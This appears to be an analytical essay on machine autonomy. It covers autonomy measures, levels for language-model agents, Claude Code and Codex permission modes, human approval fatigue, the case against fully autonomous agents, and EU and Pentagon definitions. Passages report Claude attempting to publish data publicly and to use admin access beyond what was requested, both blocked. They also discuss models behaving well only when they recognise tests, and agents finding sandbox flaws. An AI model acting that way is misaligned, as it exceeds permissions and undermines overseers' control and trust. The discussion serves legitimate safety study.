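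It follows that the goals of present-day robots aren't their own. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe defended something close to the third premise in 1974, arguing that a robot's persistence as a unit doesn't depend on its operation. A vacuum cleaner continues to exist even if it cleans badly, whereas a bacterium soon ceases to exist if it stops taking in food.

A goal may not have to matter to the system that has it. If a goal is one's own because one can examine it and give it up, a machine might have that ability and still be indifferent to how things turned out. Defenders of the argument could answer that an indifferent machine would have no reason to prefer one revision to another. But it could judge each goal by its other goals, as people do. The defenders would then have to explain why only a chain of reasons that ends in staying alive makes a goal one's own.

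The link between mattering and survival is weaker still. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. If any animal has goals of its own, spawning is surely one of the salmon's, yet pursuing it ends the salmon's self-maintenance. A defender of the link could say that the salmon's lineage has to persist, not the individual fish. But that criterion would also include vacuum cleaners, and few people would conclude that anything is at stake for them. Lodwich (2016), in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, observes that vacuum cleaners as a class also persist through what they do, because people find them useful and keep manufacturing more.

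The candle flame raises a further difficulty, because its existence depends on what it does but presumably nothing matters to it. This is consistent with the premise, which says only that such dependence is necessary for mattering. But it shows that mattering also requires something else, and the argument gives no reason why a system that never had to maintain itself couldn't have that. If the other requirement is feeling, for example, one would need a separate argument that only self-maintaining systems can feel.

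Among present-day robots, EcoBot-III is at least a partial exception, since it would have run down if it had stopped collecting food. The fact that its builders could repair and restart it doesn't separate it from living things, because some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive. A better objection is that the robot depended on its behaviour only for power, and its body would have survived without power. Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against existing robots and not against machines as such, since Varela himself thought that people could in principle build autopoietic systems. Some later researchers hold that a purely computational system can never be autopoietic.

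The argument explains well why food matters to a bacterium. It doesn't establish that nothing can matter to a system of a different kind.

### Measuring how far a system determines itself

Whether or not anything is at stake for a system, one can ask about its causal autonomy, meaning how far it determines its own states. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, tentatively proposed a way to measure autonomy using entropy, *H*, the average uncertainty about something in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let *V<sub>t</sub>* be the system's state at time *t* and let *E* be the history of its environment. The measure is

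$$A = H(V_t \mid E) - H(V_t \mid V_{t-1}, E)$$

The first term is how uncertain an observer is about the system's state after seeing only the environment, and the second is how uncertain the observer remains after also seeing the system's previous state. The difference measures how much the system's own past helps to predict its state.

Suppose that each minute a vacuum cleaner is either cleaning or resting, and a button in the hall sends it a random signal, 0 or 1. An observer sees the signals but doesn't know which state the cleaner started in.

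| How the cleaner behaves | Uncertainty given the signals | Uncertainty given its last state too | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans after a 1, rests after a 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the signals and alternates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the signals and chooses at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes state after a 1, stays as it is after a 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure gives sensible results for the first three cleaners. The obedient one scores 0, and so does the random one, which is unpredictable but determines nothing. The top score for the last cleaner is harder to justify. It gets that score because its next state depends on its last one, but it works like a lamp with a push switch, so anyone who can see what it is doing and press the button can make it do whatever they like. This cleaner has nothing but memory, and Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between memory and measured autonomy.

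The result also depends on what counts as environment. Suppose the alternating cleaner has a light that shows its current state, and the observer treats the light as part of the surroundings. The light's history now predicts the cleaner perfectly, so *A* falls from 1 to 0, even though the cleaner controls the light and the light has no effect on the cleaner. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend conditioning on the environment if the system can't influence it at all, and leaving the environment out if the system controls it completely. Most robots fall between these cases because they both change their surroundings and react to them. The measure was supposed to determine whether the system or its environment is in control, but one has to work this out before applying it.

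Anil Seth's alternative, G-autonomy, is easier to calculate from recorded data. It adapts Granger causality, a method named after the economist Clive Granger, in which one series of measurements "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, applies this to a system's own past. One predicts the system's next state from the past of its environment, then makes a second prediction that also uses the system's own past, and compares the errors:

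$$\text{G-autonomy} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance without the system's own past}}{\text{error variance with it}}$$

Suppose predicting a robot cleaner's speed from the condition of the floor gives an error variance of 4, and adding its earlier speeds reduces this to 1. Its G-autonomy is then ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If its earlier speeds didn't improve the prediction, its G-autonomy would be ln(4/4), or 0. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy, as we would expect if the measure captures something useful to an animal.

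The standard calculation of G-autonomy adds up weighted past values, so it can miss patterns that depend on combinations. In the push-switch cleaner, the last state and the signal are each useless for prediction without the other, so no weighted sum of them helps. Its G-autonomy is 0, while its score on the entropy measure is the maximum. The calculation can also overstate autonomy because of inertia. If someone pushes a trolley down a corridor and lets go, its past speed predicts its next speed very well, but the trolley isn't governing itself in any interesting sense.

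### The same score from different machinery

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, tested a range of such measures on simulated agents whose tiny neural networks had evolved to follow a path. In the simplest version of the task, the symbols for left and right turns never changed. In two harder versions, their meanings varied from trial to trial, so remembering them helped. Of 150 evolved agents, 97 completed every path, and their internal wiring was quite different.

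Albantakis calculated *A* using the agents' sensor readings in place of the environment. It was close to 0 for agents from the simplest task and about 1 bit for agents from the harder ones, but it hardly varied between agents that had evolved on the same task, so it reflected the demands of the task and not how each agent was built. A causal version, calculated by setting the network to every possible state instead of just recording the states it passes through, did vary between agents on the same task. Anyone who thinks of autonomy as a matter of organisation has good reason to prefer the causal version, because two agents can behave alike for different internal reasons.

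But even the causal version can't distinguish a living thing from a rock. Lodwich, following Bickhard and others, treats autonomy as the ability to maintain one's structure in a changing environment, and accepts that a rock has some autonomy in this sense, since its atoms hold one another in place and it withstands a good deal of interference. The entropy measure gives the rock a score of 0 if the observer already knows its shape, because there is no uncertainty for its past to remove. If the observer knows only that it has one of eight equally likely shapes, the uncertainty is 3 bits. Seeing the rock a minute earlier removes all of it, so *A* is 3, three times the score of the alternating cleaner. The causal version also gives 3 bits, because a rock carved into any of the eight shapes keeps that shape.

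Both versions detect that the rock's past fixes its future, but not whether the rock does anything to bring this about. Lodwich suggests looking at what happens after damage, since a broken leg heals but a crushed rock doesn't. Another test would be to cut off the energy supply. An active bacterium without energy eventually falls apart, while the rock stays as it was because it never did any work to hold itself together.

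## How the distinctions apply to AI agents built on language models

AI agents built on language models run on computers that other people power and repair, so they do little to maintain themselves. But people increasingly leave them to work alone. Coding agents, which read a programmer's files, edit code and run commands, are the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface.

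### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role and follow one request through all five, so that only the role changes. The table applies the levels in the same way to a coding task, fixing a web shop that charges some customers twice.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Fixing the double charge |
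|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The programmer rewrites the payment code, and the agent suggests how to finish a line |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part | The programmer traces the fault while the agent writes tests, one of which the programmer then rewrites |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and feedback, but may have no way to take over | The agent leads the repair and asks how the shop handles refunds |
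| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent repairs and tests the code, then asks to install it on the live site |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off | The agent repairs and installs the code, and the programmer reads the log |

At level 3 the agent asks open questions to learn the user's knowledge and preferences. At level 4 it chooses an answer itself and asks the user only to confirm it or to supply something it lacks, such as a password. Even at level 5 the user still has an emergency off switch.

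Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has a web browser and a command line but checks with its user before every step has more agency and less autonomy.

### Can developers choose the level?

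Feng and colleagues argue that developers can decide how autonomous an agent should be separately from how capable it is. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. This resembles the distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency. The argument is clearly right about permissions, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run the same model under very different rules about when it has to ask for permission.

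The claim is weaker where the agent has to notice when to involve the user. Suppose a developer wants the agent to ask before it changes the live shop. If separate software intercepts every attempt to install new code, the agent has to ask, however good the model is. But if the model has to work out that a harmless-looking settings file also controls the live shop, a poor model may miss this and go ahead without asking. The user is then an observer of that change, although the developer meant them to be an approver. Feng and colleagues list this difficulty among their open questions.

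The proposed test also makes an agent's level depend on its capability. In an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gets more involved in each further round until the agent reaches it, and the amount of involvement determines the level. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its coding tasks alone and 95% with a user who answers its requests for approval. It is a level 5 agent if the threshold is 60% and a level 4 agent if the threshold is 90%, even though its design is the same. A better model could also raise its level. The test therefore mostly measures how much help an agent needs, although the definition concerns how much user involvement its developers designed in.

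*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the model and its tools, without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer, and the score is based directly on what the developer built. Feng and colleagues accept it as a first step but object that code doesn't show how the agent and its user will interact.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues want an independent body to issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that specify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Since the certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, a developer who added a tool would have to renew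 it.

Certificates could help developers choose agents that work well together. A team of level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug it. Certificates could also improve safety tests that measure only what an agent achieves alone. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one that earns money unaided.

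Current coding agents would be awkward to certify because users can change the level of autonomy while the agent is running. A certificate for the whole product would have to reflect its least restricted setting, even for customers who never use it. Certifying one company's installation would be more informative, since an administrator can disable some settings. Renewal could also become a burden as vendors change default settings. Anthropic, for example, changed Claude Code's default for many customers in August 2026 and extended the change to others by late November.

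### Permission modes

Claude Code's settings are an example of adjustable autonomy. The table covers the six modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as of September 2026.

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder | The user decides |
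| Plan | Read files and explore, but not edit the code | The user approves a plan before any edits |
| Auto | Most things, subject to a second model's checks | The second model blocks them, or the user decides |
| Don't ask | Read files and use tools the user has approved in advance | The software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still need approval |

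"Don't ask" means that the software refuses any action it would otherwise ask about, although the name sounds permissive. It suits unattended scripts.

Users can add rules for particular commands. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command even in bypass mode. Allow rules can permit much more than they seem to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule by June, and that many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, a rule that allows every Python program permits almost everything. Claude Code does not apply such broad rules in auto mode.

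In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. File reads and ordinary edits in the working folder skip this review. When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier tool use, so hostile text on a web page can't manipulate the classifier directly.

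Users and administrators choose the mode, and asking Claude in chat to change it doesn't work. Bernabei and Costantino would call this adaptable automation. Auto mode is also partly adaptive, because the software gives control back to the user by asking again after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by typing "don't push" to stop Claude from sending its changes to a shared repository. The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude judges that the reason for it has passed. But the software stores the limit only in the transcript and may lose it when condensing a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which works like the absolute constraints that users of Electric Elves could set for their assistants.

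According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, has two separate settings. The sandbox, a closed-off environment, limits which files and networks Codex can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. By default, Codex can work freely in the current folder but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

A user who chooses a read-only sandbox and the approval policy "never" gets an agent that never asks for approval but can only read files. With full access and the same policy, the agent can do almost anything without asking. The user is equally uninvolved in both cases, so the agents differ in their agency, and a level of autonomy alone wouldn't show that difference.

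### Approving without reading

A permission prompt gives users the final say, but they exercise control only if they read it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

A better test is whether people notice a harmful command. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Only six testers caught a command that auto mode would have allowed, so adding human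 review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers had less to lose in a practice environment than programmers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, a gap this wide is hard to attribute to the setting alone, and the fall in refusals over a session suggests that people get tired of reading prompts. Feng and colleagues had worried that level 4 would lead to this kind of rubber-stamping.

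The experiment also complicates defining autonomy by how little the user is involved. By that definition, switching from manual to auto mode makes the agent more autonomous. But the switch also replaces the user with a stricter reviewer, which in this test would have let through far fewer dangerous commands, so the agent has less freedom to act even though it is more independent of its user.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

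In its February study, Anthropic measured autonomy partly by the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew considerably, as the first row of the table shows.

| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
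| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can finish the same work sooner and so look less autonomous. But the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so better models can't be the only cause. People were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

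The two rows on experience show that experienced users more often let Claude act without approving each step, and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so people had to choose to stop approving. Auto mode is now the default, so a beginner may be using it only because they haven't changed the settings, and the same statistic would be weaker evidence of trust.

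Claude also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to let the user choose between approaches. In another 11%, it stopped to request approval or confirmation. Anthropic recommends training models to recognise when they are uncertain and to ask. Yet according to the current documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which partly works against that training. Mixed initiative therefore depends on the product as well as the model, since the product affects how often the agent hands decisions back to the user.

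Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the important choices, which counting interruptions doesn't reveal. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and assign each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is mostly subservient autonomy, although Claude also helps decide what the work should be, since it makes about 30% of the planning decisions.

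Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with about 12 in experts' sessions and about five in novices'. Experts did not necessarily give Claude more discretion, because they frame their directions more precisely, and in Falcone and Castelfranchi's account a precise instruction leaves the contractor less to decide. For example, an expert who lists every rule that an accounting program must follow may start a long chain of actions while making most of the important decisions themselves.

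### What agents can finish alone

OpenAI has measured self-sufficiency more directly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. A single autonomy level for "research" would hide this difference.

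These percentages depend on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give better agents harder problems, the success rate could stay the same or fall while the agents improve. Longer tasks still involve people. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would leave out these tasks, in which the agents were useful but not self-sufficient.

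Anthropic thinks that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while Claude Code's turns were far shorter. But METR's figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, and Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised when mistakes would be serious. The estimate is already old. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

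### Able but not permitted

A sandbox prevents an agent from taking certain actions, whether or not it would choose to take them. To learn what it would choose, testers have to leave some forbidden actions possible. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, these actions are performable but not permitted.

Suppose testers weaken a sandbox so that a model could use passwords or files from outside it. An older model uses them in 40 of 100 scenarios, and a newer one in five. If the newer model is also better at finding security flaws, its lower rate is probably not due to a lack of ability.

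It would be harder to conclude that the newer model respects the rules, since it might have stayed inside only because it recognised the test. The delivery robot that weighs penalties also left the fire door closed when it expected the hospital to catch it. Telling the two explanations apart would take tests in which the model doesn't suspect that anyone is checking, and these are hard to build for a model that is good at recognising tests. The result also wouldn't show how often either model would break out of a sound sandbox.

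An agent can exceed its permissions without pursuing goals of its own. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions. Both look like what Falcone and Castelfranchi call collaborative conflicts, since Claude was trying to do what its users had asked. Claude needed to understand better what its users wanted beyond the task, or to have a firm limit on what it could do. More obedience to the immediate goal would not have prevented either conflict.

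### When the operator is another agent

Many agents now take their instructions from other agents. One may divide a programming job into parts, give each part to a subagent, and combine the results. People are also running more agents at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number of researchers were using four or more agents at the same time. As with Sellner and colleagues' robots, several agents then need the same operator, unless another program answers some of their requests.

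Feng and colleagues allow for this by defining the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". This makes their levels usable for teams of agents, but a low level no longer guarantees that a person is involved. Suppose a programmer approves one plan, and a lead agent then directs ten subagents through ten actions each, checking every action before it happens. Each subagent has little autonomy on their scale because its user, the lead agent, is closely involved, even though the programmer made only one decision and the subagents took 100 actions. Kugele and colleagues' ratio has the same weakness. If the lead agent's instructions count as user input, a subagent that gets one at every step scores 0, even if no person has looked at its work.

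Castelfranchi's relational account handles this case better, because it requires saying whom an agent is autonomous from. The subagents depend heavily on the lead agent and hardly at all on the programmer from moment to moment. A certificate for such a team would need at least two entries, one for the subagents' independence from the lead agent and one for the team's independence from people.

The approver can also be a machine. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent takes over from the user in deciding whether the main agent may cross the sandbox boundary. The main agent keeps the same sandbox and approval policy and gains no new permissions in advance, but it now depends on the reviewer's judgement instead of the user's. A reviewer that misunderstands the user's wishes could approve something the user would have refused.

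Claude Code's auto mode checks subagents at three points. A classifier examines the task before a subagent starts, reviews the subagent's actions during the run under the same rules as the parent agent's, and checks its work and final report at the end. A subagent's own settings can't loosen these rules. If the classifier finds a problem at the last check, the software still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. The parent agent then has to decide how to respond to the warning, as a human operator would.

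## How much independent control to give a machine

When a machine fails, a person usually takes over. Experiments suggest that people do this worse the more the machine had been doing for them.

### People who supervise

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one arrangement as more automated than another if the machine did more at any of the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model, or if it took on later stages such as deciding and acting. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the arrangements within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend.

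| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the trade-off, called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther. The other two trends are only borderline significant.

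This is probably because people who choose each action have to keep track of the situation. A driver who has followed a satellite navigator's directions for an hour may not know which town they are in when the screen goes blank. The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the extra automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with taus of 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for recovery. Going by the individual results, though, only two of those six measured recovery, so the recovery figure is fragile.

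Onnasch's group found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and they doubt the popular advice that medium automation is best. They advise only that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure matters.

How much recovery matters depends on how often the machine fails. Let *b* be what automation gains each time it works, *c* what it loses each time it breaks down, and *p* the chance of a breakdown. Automation is worth having if

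$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

Suppose a system saves 2 minutes on each job it completes but loses 58 minutes each time it fails. It is worth using if it fails less than once in 30 jobs. A more automated version saves 4 minutes but loses 196 when it fails, because by then nobody knows what it was doing. That version has to fail less than once in 50 jobs. If both fail once in 40, the hospital or factory should choose the less automated one, even though the other saves twice as much time when nothing fails. In practice, nobody knows how much time a failure will lose until something has gone badly wrong.

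Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. All but four of the experiments used students as participants, which is another reason to trust the direction of the trade-off more than its size.

Studies of driving also disagree, which is why Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a new meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*. In some earlier studies, partial automation left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, while in others the workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

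For AI agents, the best recent evidence is Anthropic's test in which few of the paid testers refused a dangerous command. The test measured whether people catch a bad action, which is a different skill from recovery, but a programmer who has approved 200 changes without reading them would presumably find it hard to finish the job alone. The test also suggests a gap in the advice to keep people involved in choosing actions. The testers had the final say over every command, but they were approving choices the agent had already made, which takes much less thought than choosing for themselves.

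Leaving the final decision to a person can still help keep that person alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made that decision. This shows that they were more alert, but not that they made good decisions about the weapon.

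### The argument against fully autonomous agents

If people supervise badly once a machine does most of the work, one response is to limit how much it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue against building agents at the top of a five-level scale. The levels depend on how much of a program's operation the language model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to use and how, then whether to carry on. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Their argument has roughly four premises, which concern different kinds of autonomy.

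| Premise | Kind of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Each higher level gives the model control that developers or users had | Independence from people while the program runs |
| The more control people give up, the more risk they face | The same, though the risk also depends on the agent's ability and tools |
| An agent that can write and run code beyond the limits people set could override human control | Control over its own permissions |
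| Full autonomy has no clear benefit to outweigh these harms | Whichever kind "full autonomy" means |

The first premise is true more or less by the design of the scale, but even a "fully autonomous" agent may have only subservient autonomy. In the sample code for the top level, for instance, the program writes code in response to a user's request.

For the second premise, Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. They find growing risk for nine of them, and both new benefits and new risks for the other five, including efficiency and assistance to users. They worked from product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, so they offer a careful list of what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Some of the risks come more from an agent's tools than from its independence. They warn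 that an agent connected to someone's bank account could drain it, but a very simple program with the same access could too.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is ambiguous because the paper describes full autonomy in two ways. The text defines it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", whereas the table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Coding agents routinely do that inside a sandbox. If that is enough, the conclusion rules out tools that programmers already rely on, and the premise is doubtful for those tools, because an agent can write a program inside a sandbox without gaining access to anything outside it. If the agent must also be able to exceed its limits, the premise is nearly true by definition but covers far fewer agents.

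Mitchell and colleagues have a reason for linking the two. At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way to do so that they didn't foresee. Developers can block the connection at the network level, outside the agent's reach. This works if the block has no flaws, but if it has any, it becomes less reliable as the agent gets better at finding them.

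Some people hope that fully autonomous AI would teach us about human intelligence, compensate for human irrationality or help solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. This seems right, since none of these benefits obviously requires an agent that can remove its own limits.

A more serious objection is that human oversight also fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. But those people had independent information and a few minutes to use it. The testers who approved dangerous commands had little information beyond the prompt, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the same commands. So more human involvement doesn't always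 make a system safer. But people installed that classifier and can switch it off. Its success is a reason to let a machine review individual actions, and people can still set the agent's limits.

Some tasks are also too fast or too remote for supervision. NASA's Remote Agent had to deal with urgent faults before a signal could reach Earth, and a ship's defences may have to stop many missiles at once. These examples show that a person cannot always approve every action, but in both cases people can still choose the goal and the limits beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues ask only for "some level of control", which those earlier choices could satisfy.

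The strongest objection is that "fully autonomous" conflates several properties. An agent may work unwatched, write its own code, exceed its permissions or choose its own final goals, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, a thermostat works unwatched but does none of the rest, while a coding agent in manual mode writes code with a person approving each command. The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody should build an agent able to remove the limits people have placed on it. That conclusion concerns permissions and leaves open how much such an agent may do within them.

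### How laws use the word

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

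That last duty isn't in force yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports that the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

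The Act makes the amount of oversight depend partly on a system's level of autonomy, but it doesn't provide a scale or specify which functions count. For example, software that ranks job applicants may score them without the recruiter but leave the recruiter to decide whom to interview, so it is unclear whether its level of autonomy is high or low. The term "human involvement" also doesn't specify which people it covers. The employer's staff may be able to override a score, while the applicants, whom it affects most, cannot.

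The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is much more specific, naming both a party (the operator) and a matter (the choice of target). It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after an operator has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that finds its own way to a tank and times its own attack is therefore still semi-autonomous if an operator picked the tank.

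Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that destroy equipment to defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Weapons must also keep to the time and area their commanders intended. If they cannot, they must break off or ask the operator, which is in effect a transfer-of-control strategy.

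The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what people intend them to do, so a drone that can choose targets but is not meant to seems to fit both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack. The directive's approval rules depend on a weapon's intended use, so changing that use could matter as much as changing the software.

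Just Security also describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches for tanks that it classifies as having been in the formation, it is unclear whether the operator or the swarm has selected them.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, and international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 text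 of the directive allows for weapons that choose and attack targets with no operator input after activation, so it doesn't require a human "in the loop" in the usual sense, although a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

These definitions may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that finds and assigns targets as well as the weapon that hits them. This would close a gap, because an operator who chooses from a software-generated list may be selecting targets in name only.

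Other parts of the Pentagon use "autonomous" more loosely. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a planned headquarters due to start work by October 2027. The memo describes the headquarters' mission of "autonomous warfare" in terms of cheap "unmanned capabilities". A drone that a pilot steers remotely is unmanned, but it isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive.

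### A hospital delivery robot

A hospital that buys a delivery robot could avoid this vagueness by deciding separately how much control to give the robot over each matter. For each decision, the hospital would consider whether people can undo a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, and whether there is time to consult anyone. These considerations often favor different amounts of control.

| Matter | Can people undo a mistake? | Is there time to ask? | Possible harm | Freedom to give the robot |
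|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Usually | Rarely | Low | Full, within permitted areas |
| Order of deliveries | Not if a sample spoils | Sometimes | Low to severe | Wide, under the hospital's priorities |
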